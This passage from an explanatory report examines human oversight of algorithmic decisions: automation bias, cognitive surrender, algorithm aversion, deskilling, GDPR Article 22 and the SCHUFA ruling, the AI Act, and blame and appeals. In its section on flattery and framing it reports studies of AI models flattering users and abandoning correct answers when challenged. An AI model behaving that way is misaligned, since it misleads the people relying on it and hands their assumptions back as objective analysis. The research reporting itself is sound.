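Deferral would not protect a town with a gap in its flood wall, because the system could be confident about the river level and never refer the decision to the officer. Averaging might not protect it either. If the officer knows about the gap and puts the chance of a flood at 90%, while the system puts it at 2%, an average weighted 80–20 toward the system gives about 20%. The right response is to find out why the estimates differ so much, so an authority could average them on most nights and require a conversation whenever they are far apart.

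### What accuracy leaves out

Most of these studies count all errors equally, though some are worse than others. In the opening example, suppose all 40 errors that the reviewer corrected were missed tumours, and all 60 new errors were unnecessary follow-up scans. Accuracy still falls to 88%, but the review is worthwhile if missing a tumour is more than one and a half times as bad as an unnecessary scan. However, lowering the machine's action threshold might achieve the same thing, as with the flood barrier.

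People may also depart from a prediction because they have a different aim. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the Virginia tool gave them higher risk scores. A judge might accept the prediction and still think a 19-year-old deserves a shorter sentence. If judges had followed the tool strictly, fewer people would have gone to prison, reoffending would have risen slightly, and young defendants would have received longer sentences relative to older ones. A study that measures only reoffending would count leniency towards young defendants as a mistake. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses the Virginia case to argue that risk scores fit badly with sentencing, where judges have several aims at once.

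The effects of review can also change over time. Virginia's judges altered their sentences when the tool was introduced, but later relied on it less. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using a tool. The paper proposes starting and withdrawing the tool at different times for different people, so that researchers could compare a doctor's first week with the tool to her fiftieth and see how well she does when it is taken away.

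## Whether people who receive guidance still use their own judgement

A doctor whose results improve with a tool may be using it wisely or just copying it. Her accuracy is much the same either way when the tool is right, so the difference shows mainly when it is wrong. A doctor who uses her own judgement overrides bad advice more often than good advice, while one who copies everything or overrides at random overrides both equally often.

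### How control moves to the system

Aghion and Tirole's model explains how an official can lose control of decisions she has every right to make. Suppose 1,000 alerts reach an official over a winter. She has time to check 10% of them properly, and the system has a recommendation for 98%. If the alerts she checks are typical in this respect, they divide like this:

| Alerts | Share | Who in effect decides |
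|---|---|---|
| She checks them | 10% | The official |
| She doesn't check, and the system has a recommendation | 0.90 × 0.98 = 88.2% | The system |
| She doesn't check, and the system has no recommendation | 0.90 × 0.02 = 1.8% | Nobody, so the default applies |

The official isn't being careless when she approves the 882 unchecked recommendations, since choosing blindly would probably be worse.

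The model also implies that she should check less as the system improves. As before, *B* is her gain from the option she would choose with full information, *e* is the chance that the system has a recommendation, and *α* is the share of *B* she can expect from it. Accepting recommendations unchecked gives her *αeB* on average, so learning enough to choose for herself is worth an extra

(1 − *αe*)*B*

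That comes to 70% of *B* with a poor system (*e* = 0.5, *α* = 0.6) and about 7% with a good one (*e* = 0.98, *α* = 0.95). If an investigation costs a fifth of *B*, she should investigate when the system is poor but not when it is good. Each decision not to investigate is sensible, but after a few years she may have forgotten how to do it.

Urgency has a similar effect, because checking takes time. Aghion and Tirole show that when the chance to act will soon be gone, a superior does best to check more briefly, or not at all if she trusts the subordinate enough. They also note that company directors who get involved only once the annual report is finished usually have to approve it. An official who first hears of a problem when the system recommends a solution is in much the same position.

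The 88% is a share of decisions, not of consequences. If the 100 alerts she checks account for 60% of the possible damage, she still controls most of what matters. But she needs to find those alerts without relying on the system. If she checks only the alerts it ranks highest, she will miss any serious alert it wrongly ranks near the bottom.

The official in the model at least knows which decisions she hasn't made herself, but experiments suggest that real people are often less aware of this.

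### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" to describe people adopting an AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny. The paper distinguishes this from using a tool, such as a calculator, to help with their own reasoning.

In their first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions for which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Here is a question of that type: a coat and a scarf cost £110 together, and the coat costs £100 more than the scarf, so how much is the scarf? The answer is £5, but many people think it is £10. One group worked alone, and the other could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

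| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. The 80% figure overstates the harm, because people working alone also got more than half of the questions wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. On the same figures, if people used a chatbot in the same way, it would raise their average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

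More worryingly, people were poor at telling good advice from bad. They overrode wrong answers only 20% of the time, and right ones 7% of the time. Having the chatbot also made them more confident, and an official who already feels sure has little reason to look further. Average self-rated confidence was 77% with the chatbot, compared with 65% for people working alone, and those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

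A second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per question. They answered fewer questions correctly, but there was no clear sign that the time limit made them worse at telling good advice from bad.

These were short puzzles with little at stake, and the chatbot was wrong far more often than most institutions would tolerate. An officer with 20 years of experience with a river also has more knowledge to check a machine's answer against than someone facing an unfamiliar puzzle.

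### Cadets, managers and drivers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested people closer to a real job. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to say whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, and compared them with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university and took the same test. Each person had up to ten seconds to identify an aircraft. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right.

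In the easier rounds, where people had enough information to check the advice, members of the public switched to the AI's wrong answer in an estimated 18.2% of cases and cadets in 8.3%. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested. The public responded about equally to tested and untested sources.

The difference may come from military training or from skill. In the practice rounds the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but five practice images are a rough measure of skill. The groups also took the test three years apart. And matching wing shapes to a guide is very different from deciding whether a troop movement is a bluff, so the result is weak evidence about foreign-policy judgement.

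People may also check work less carefully when they know a machine produced it. Emma Wiles of Boston University and the Boston Consulting Group found that managers missed errors in documents they believed an AI agent had written, but caught the same errors when they believed a person had written them. People may fail to step in even when they can see the danger. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes a Volvo Cars test in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road.

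A system's good record can make people more likely to rely on it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This fits Aghion and Tirole's account, in which people have less reason to check a better system.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

A reviewer's own judgement can also make decisions less fair. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for "selective adherence", the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In their experiments in the Netherlands, people made decisions with a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert.

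In an experiment with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow a prediction that fitted a stereotype about the person's group. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, the pattern did not appear. They suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm when dealing with childcare benefits. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result, and the effect may be weak or limited to certain settings.

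The experiments therefore don't show that civil servants follow advice selectively. The evidence from judges in Kentucky and Virginia is stronger because it comes from real decisions. An agency can check its own records for the same problem, but it has to calculate the acceptance rate for each group separately. If officials accept 80% of unfavourable predictions about one group and 40% about another of the same size, the overall rate of 60% would make it look as if they were using their own judgement.

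### Losing the ability to disagree

Even a reviewer who wants to check the machine may gradually lose the skill to do it. Shaw and Nave cite Budzyń and colleagues (2025) as evidence that repeated reliance on AI can erode doctors' unaided performance. That study examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. In the three months before the tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the tool.

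A fall that large would be unlikely by chance, but the study was observational. The two periods involved different patients, and the doctors' workload or other conditions may have changed too. Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have paid less attention on days when nothing highlighted polyps. A doctor might recover her concentration after a week without the tool, whereas a lost skill would take retraining. A trial that gave the tool to randomly chosen doctors and later withdrew it could help show which had happened.

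The way a system presents its advice may affect how quickly people stop checking it. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that systems that gave direct answers led to more reliance over time than systems that supported people's own deliberation. When the advice later turned out to be wrong, people who had come to rely on it missed even obvious errors. He gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

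Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge?* that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the facts accurately, judge what matters to them or act on that judgement. They point out that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS needn't be any less in control. Similarly, the river authority could safely let its officers forget how to calculate water flow by hand, as long as they can still recognise a broken gauge.

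### Flattery and framing

A person can work hard on a decision and still be influenced by how the machine describes the situation. Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?* that AI may amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis." The leader would then mistake her own assumptions for a second opinion.

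Suppose a president is 70% sure that a rival is bluffing. An honest adviser would agree with her 90% of the time if she were right and 30% of the time if she were wrong. If that adviser agrees, she should become more confident:

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 87.5%

Suppose a person is 70% confident in her judgement and consults a flatterer, which agrees with her 90% of the time whether she is right or wrong. Its agreement is no evidence that she is right, so her confidence should stay at 70%. If she mistakes it for an honest adviser that is three times as likely to agree when she is right as when she is wrong, her confidence will rise to 87.5%.

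There is good evidence that AI models flatter people about personal matters. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports on a study in *Science* in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts where other internet users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single flattering exchange made participants up to 28% less willing to apologise or repair a relationship. Telling them that the answer came from an AI made no difference.

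People also trusted the flattering answers more. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports that Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, thinks users know that models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic. If he is right, warning a president about flattery may not protect her from its effects.

Findings about quarrels between friends may not apply to foreign policy. A president also has staff who can object to what the AI tells her, though they have careers to protect and may flatter her too.

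Models can also change their answers when users challenge them. Jacobs, in *Your AI assistant isn't confused, it just wants to agree with you*, describes a 2025 study in which this happened about 60% of the time. Newer models may behave differently. The same article cites a survey in which risk forecasting and scenario planning were among companies' most common uses of AI. An executive who dislikes a forecast could keep asking "are you sure?" until it becomes more favorable, then show the board only the final version.

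The framing of a question can have a similar effect without any flattery. A minister who asks how to respond to a rival's planned attack has already assumed that the rival will attack. An AI could give her an excellent list of responses without questioning that assumption. If she asked instead what the rival was likely to do, she might learn that an attack was improbable.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

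Sharma and colleagues looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations between ordinary users and Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. An automated tool rated whether each conversation might lead the user to believe something false, leave a moral judgement to the AI, or hand over a personal decision or action that depended on the user's values. Even the most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about subjects such as relationships.

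Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and seem to have sent it unchanged. A few later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me." They had kept their formal authority, since they pressed "send" themselves.

The study mostly measures the potential for harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what people did next. It also provides little evidence about officials, who use AI for different purposes and whose colleagues often check their work. Problem conversations appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but that trend comes from conversations that users chose to give feedback on, and the mix of users giving feedback may have changed.

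The most useful finding for an institution choosing an AI adviser may be that users gave the problem conversations higher approval ratings than average. If a government chose a forecasting tool by asking ministers which one they preferred, it might end up with the one that agreed with them most. A better test would be whether the forecasts change when the user's stated opinion changes but the facts stay the same.

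### Rejecting good advice

An institution that worries only about over-reliance may ignore good advice. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, correctly identified an approaching plane as a civilian airliner. The crew rejected that identification and shot the plane down.

Researchers call unwarranted rejection of a machine's advice "algorithm aversion". Kahn and colleagues report it in about 45% of trials for both cadets and the public, far more often than automation bias. However, they counted every failure to switch after correct advice, apparently including cases where the person had already identified the plane correctly and had no reason to switch. Only about half of the trials offered correct advice, so if those cases were excluded, a 45% rate would mean that people rejected nine in ten correct recommendations.

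Other experiments provide better evidence. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform a human. They lost more confidence in the algorithm than in the human forecaster after similar mistakes. However, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Experienced professionals who made forecasts in their work gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate. Flood officers are experienced and see every false alarm, so they may be more prone to aversion than newcomers.

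It can be hard to tell aversion from a sound objection, even in oneself. Scott Alexander admitted that it looked bad to dismiss the low AI forecasts for his own movement's treaty, but he had a fair reason, since these systems have little track record on such unusual events. The same reason would have applied to a forecast of 60%, but he might then have been less inclined to mention it. A minister could guard against this by writing down, before she sees a system's answers, which kinds of question she will trust it on.

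### What helps, and what it costs

One of the simplest remedies for over-reliance is to ask people to record their own view before they see the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think first, such as having them wait for the advice, in an experiment with 199 people. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more.

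Recording a view first can also make people stick to it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The study was small, but it suggests that recording a view first may do more to keep a person's view independent than to help her decide whose view is better. That independence is still valuable if the institution plans to average her view with the AI's.

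Writing down a view also takes time. At three minutes each, 1,000 alerts would take 50 hours. The official has time to check 100 alerts, so she could pick 50 at random from the 1,000 and write down her view of only those, which would take two and a half hours. She could choose the other 50 herself. The random sample would gradually show how often she and the system are each right, and it would include some alerts that the system had ranked too low.

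Shaw and Nave tested pay and feedback in a third experiment, with 450 people. Some of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. They overrode the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed its right answers slightly more often. Their override rate was about 35 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones, compared with about 8 points for the others. They were therefore better at telling when to trust the chatbot, not just more suspicious of it, though they still followed most of its wrong answers.

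The experiment combined pay with feedback, so we can't tell which mattered more. Feedback is easy to get on flood warnings, but judges can't find out what the defendants they jail would have done if released. Pay must also reward officers for accuracy rather than for overriding advice, or they will reject good advice to earn more.

Explanations are less reliable. Spatola cites Stanford research that found they reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task alone and people have a reason to check. A link to the gauge reading behind a flood warning might meet those conditions, but a 40-page rationale would not.

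People who reject good advice may accept it if they can adjust it. In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts even slightly. An authority might let officers move a flood probability by up to two percentage points, so 12% could become anything from 10% to 14%. This would limit the damage from bad adjustments, but an officer who knew of a gap in the flood wall would need to make a much larger change.

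To keep their skills, people need to do some of the work without the machine, as airline pilots do when they sometimes fly by hand. In medicine, this may harm patients. If a tool helped doctors find adenomas in 33% of patients instead of 28%, a hospital that switched it off for practice would miss adenomas in about five more of every 100 patients examined without it. Practising on recorded examinations would put no patients at risk, but it would train doctors only to spot polyps, not to steer the camera to them.

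## Who answers for decisions based on machine guidance

A reviewer who no longer has the time or skill to check a machine may still sign the decision. If it goes wrong, the reviewer and the company that built the system can blame each other. The law has to settle who made a decision before anyone can answer for it. The EU's highest court faced that question when a woman in Germany failed to get a loan.

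### A credit score that was already a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells banks and other firms information about people's creditworthiness. It scores each person's probability of repaying a loan, based on the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough explanation of how it calculated scores. It refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

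The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) for guidance. The question was about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) explains that the article applies if three conditions hold:

1. There is a decision.
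2. The decision is "based solely on automated processing", which includes profiling.
3. It has legal effects on a person or affects the person in a similarly significant way.

Everyone accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU therefore ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision when it plays "a determining role" in whether someone gets credit.

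Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to have a human step in, put their side of the case and contest the result. The CJEU press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) notes that the German court that referred the case still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

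### Why a signature doesn't settle the matter

SCHUFA argued that its score was preparation and the bank's refusal was the decision. If the court had agreed, a bank could have had an employee sign each refusal and claimed the decision was no longer "solely" automated, while SCHUFA could have said that it had decided nothing. OQ would then have had no one to ask for an explanation, because the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

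The court avoided this gap by looking at an earlier step. No one at SCHUFA considered OQ's case before the score went out, and later approval at the bank can't change that.

If the bank's employees made the decisions themselves, often lending to people with low scores because of other things they knew, the score would no longer have a determining role. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, points out that the ruling depends on the factual finding about how banks behave.

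That finding can be hard to make, and the court set no percentage. Suppose a bank refuses 96 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 90 of them based on the rest of the file, the score changed about six decisions. If they would have refused only 30, it changed about 66. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, much as the Dane County judge often agreed with the bail recommendation even without having seen it. A bank that wants to prove its staff make the decisions could have them decide a random sample of applications without the score.

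Article 22 also covers only decisions about individuals that rest on their personal data. A flood forecast computed from gauge and rainfall readings uses no personal data, so a resident couldn't use the article to challenge an evacuation order based on it. The article might apply if the authority used health records to rank households for rescue.

The article's wording may change, since the European Commission proposed revising it as part of a wider simplification of digital law. But *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that a draft compromise between member states appeared to drop that revision.

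### What the AI Act will require

Article 22 says little about how a human reviewer should work. The EU's AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, which include those that score credit applicants or sort job applications. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
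- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each checker catches 40% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 64%. They catch fewer if the second checker sees that the first has approved the match and goes along with it.

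According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system has its own duties. It must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and tell the provider and the regulator.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but just before then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private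 lender could therefore keep using an old, unchanged system without ever coming under Article 14, though Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply.

The duties may also fall on the wrong party. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can display a warning, but the lender decides how much time a reviewer gets for each file. The Act requires "necessary support" without specifying how much time that includes.

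### When oversight is more than a formality

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, tried to fill in such details in September 2025. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) offers practical advice rather than a legal interpretation. It adopts Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, such as having enough information and a real power to intervene. It mainly adds that the organisation, not just the overseer, has to make these conditions possible.

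Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to change the result in every case, but they had effective control over few cases because they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to make changes. Some local managers also discouraged or banned changes because they feared questions from their own superiors.

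The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time, training them on examples of the system's failures and making sure they can override it without fear for their jobs. It also wants organisations to presume that a process is automated where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, which resembles the reasoning in the SCHUFA case. An organisation that followed this advice couldn't cite a reviewer's presence alone as proof that people were making the decisions.

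It also recommends regular outside audits. One audit found that Spanish police followed an algorithm's assessment of the risk of domestic violence in 95% of cases. Agreement alone doesn't prove that the police were copying the algorithm, so tests with known answers are more informative. Some luggage screeners already take such tests. Software inserts images of fictional threats into their X-rays at unpredictable times, then immediately shows them whether they spotted the threat.

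Even an alert, well-trained reviewer with plenty of time may not protect the person being judged. The EDPS describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair system than from an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

### Rules in the United States

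The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Its main federal policy on the subject, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, governs federal agencies' own use of AI. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. As in the SCHUFA ruling, having a human in the process doesn't take a system out of this category. Agencies must test such systems, assess their likely effects, train the people who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after giving written reasons, and the memorandum doesn't bind private lenders or state courts.

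A 2020 Washington State law lets state and local agencies use facial recognition in certain cases only if high-impact decisions are "subject to meaningful human review" (Green, 2021, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). Agencies must also publish an accountability report and take public comments on it before they start using a system.

| Rule | What it covers | What it asks of reviewers | What it offers people outside the agency or company |
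|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions about individuals made solely by automated means | To step in when the person asks | A right to give their view and contest the decision |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk systems | Competence, training and authority | Notice that a system is being used on them |
| US federal memorandum | High-impact AI in federal agencies | Training and suitable oversight | Human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
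| Washington State law | Facial recognition in state and local agencies | Training and the authority to change the decision | A say before the agency adopts the system |

### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

Washington's law is one of 41 policies and official documents that Ben Green examined. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that staff must be free to use their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green thinks all three approaches fail, for related reasons.

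Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to escape, because an agency can add a person who approves everything. A right to ask for human review after a decision puts the burden on people who have already suffered harm, many of whom don't know about the right or can't afford to use it. Giving staff real discretion doesn't solve the problem, since they are often bad at telling which outputs are wrong. London police who used live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Policies that call for meaningful review also don't give a standard for recognising it.

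Green's more serious charge is that these rules do harm. A promise of human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a system it should have rejected. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin case about risk scores, the court accepted an imperfect program partly because judges kept their discretion. When such a system later causes harm, its vendor and the agency can say a person was free to overrule it.

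The evidence on reviewers has become more mixed since Green wrote. Human judgement seems to have helped in the child protection trial, but most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm, so people writing rules can't safely assume that adding a reviewer will help. The mixed evidence weakens the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it supports Green's proposed remedy.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a system before using it. The agency would explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency shouldn't use it, even with a human reviewer. The agency would then publish its justification and could proceed only after democratic review and approval. People would keep control mainly by deciding whether and how to use the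 system.

The best evidence on oversight comes from watching real staff use a tool, but an agency can't do that until it has permission to use the tool. The child protection agency dealt with this problem by introducing its score in a randomly chosen part of its cases. A legislature could similarly approve a limited trial first, and give full approval only if the results were good.

Approval also goes out of date. A developer may update the system, or the agency may halve the number of reviewers, so the agency would need to make its case again after major changes. That takes time, and the delay harms people if the old process was worse. An elected body can still approve a bad system, particularly if most of the people the system harms have little political influence.

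### The moral crumple zone

Green warns that oversight rules can push the blame for an algorithm's mistakes onto junior staff. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish had already named this pattern the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person nearest to a failing system absorbs the blame, which protects the system.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been watching a television show on her phone. Investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers alert. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

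The driver did neglect her job, so the case isn't a pure example. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, watching a machine that rarely needs help and reacting within seconds when it does. Punishing her doesn't make that task easier for other drivers.

Blame can also make oversight worse. The EDPS notes that reviewers may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation turns out to have been correct. Suppose a reviewer gets *k* times as much blame for a mistaken override as for wrongly following the machine, and believes that an override has a probability *q* of being right. Overriding exposes her to less blame on average only if

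*q* > *k*/(*k* + 1)

If *k* is 3, she will override the machine only when she is more than 75% sure it is wrong. If *k* is 9, she needs to be 90% sure. In either case, if she is 60% sure, she will follow the machine, although overriding would be the better choice if both kinds of mistake do equal harm. An agency could tell its reviewers to think for themselves and still train them to agree with the machine by how it assigns blame.

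### Naming a responsible official

If blaming the reviewer is unfair, an institution might prefer to blame "the process" rather than any person. That leaves people like OQ where SCHUFA wanted to leave her, with each party saying another is responsible. Naming a responsible official prevents this and gives that person a strong reason to find problems early, as with the bank manager in Kuala Lumpur whom regulators hold responsible for a lending model.

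Whether it is fair to name one official as responsible for a machine-guided decision depends on what that official controls. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients reported and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume. Naming the clerk who handled a notice would have created a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A senior official who could change the targets or halt the scheme would have been a better choice.

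Such an official couldn't inspect every notice, but could reasonably be required to explain why the agency chose the system, how it knew that staff would catch errors, how long staff had for each case, and how it responded to complaints. Green wants agencies to answer much the same questions before they start. If a named official signed the written justification, the public would know whom to ask and could compare the answers with what the agency had promised.

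This could still go wrong if a company appoints a "head of responsible AI" with no power to switch anything off, who would then take the blame for harm they couldn't prevent. The official may also have moved on before the harm comes to light. The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose proposals the EDPS summarises, suggests rotating people through oversight roles so that they don't grow too close to the organisations they watch. This should make them more independent, but more of them will have left by the time someone asks questions. Responsibility and good records should therefore stay with the post, and the agency or company should remain liable for compensation whoever holds it.

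### What it takes to contest a decision

Finding the right person to blame may not help the person an institution misjudged. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that research on human oversight usually focuses on whether the professional using the system, such as a judge or caseworker, exercises good judgement, and neglects whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the decision.

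Ji makes this point about research, but it also fits much of the law. The list in Article 14 of the AI Act covers only what the overseer must be able to do. Elsewhere in the Act, Article 26 entitles people to know when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, and another part gives some of them a right to an explanation.

To contest a decision, a person must know that a score influenced it and have reasons specific enough to check. A rejected applicant may never suspect that a score was involved. If she is told that she missed two payments in March, she can show that she made them, which she couldn't do if told only that her score was too low.

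Trade secrecy need not prevent a company from explaining an automated decision. In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that the scoring company must explain, in a form people can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula isn't enough. If the company claims that some of this is a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

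Some researchers have worked on explanations that tell a person what would have to change for them to get a different result. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had owed £200 less. That is useful if she can pay off £200. But, as Ji points out, these explanations usually take the system's target as given. They tell her how to satisfy the lender's rule, though she may instead want to argue that the rule is unfair or that the debt isn't hers.

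An appeal also needs a reviewer who can change the outcome and can check evidence beyond the original output. If an applicant says that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name, a reviewer who can see only the score will probably confirm it, while one who can call the creditor might settle the question in ten minutes.

Individual appeals will still miss most mistakes. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses benefits to 1,000 people, 10% of them appeal and half of those win. The appeals correct 50 mistakes and leave 950 in place. If the agency investigates why those 50 cases went wrong, it may find that one faulty data field caused 400 of the refusals, and it can then reopen all 400 without waiting for anyone to complain. The EDPS recommends using appeals and complaints this way, as evidence about the system.

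Some faults in an algorithm are visible only when people compare their results. In 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. A single student couldn't have shown from their own grade alone that the algorithm was unfair, since teachers' predictions are often generous. Comparing results across schools showed that disadvantaged students had lost out disproportionately. Students protested, and the government abandoned the algorithm's grades within days of publishing them.

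An appeal can also succeed too late. A student who wins hers in November may already have lost her university place for that year, and a corrected grade doesn't give it back. Ji argues that institutions should acknowledge and repair such lost alternatives when an AI-guided decision fails. For the student, that might mean a guaranteed place the following autumn. No appeal can reverse the decision for a family whose house flooded because the barrier stayed open, so they need an explanation and perhaps compensation. Their best chance to contest it was before the storm, when the council was setting the threshold.

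## The roles people keep in cabinets, boards and public agencies

Institutions have so far kept several jobs for people, including setting a flood threshold before a storm. A few governments, however, have given an AI system a seat or title that would normally belong to a person. Those appointments got a lot of attention, but more ordinary arrangements, in weather offices and in a state pilot for acne prescriptions, show more clearly who does what once people start to rely on a machine.

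### An adviser to the Emirati cabinet

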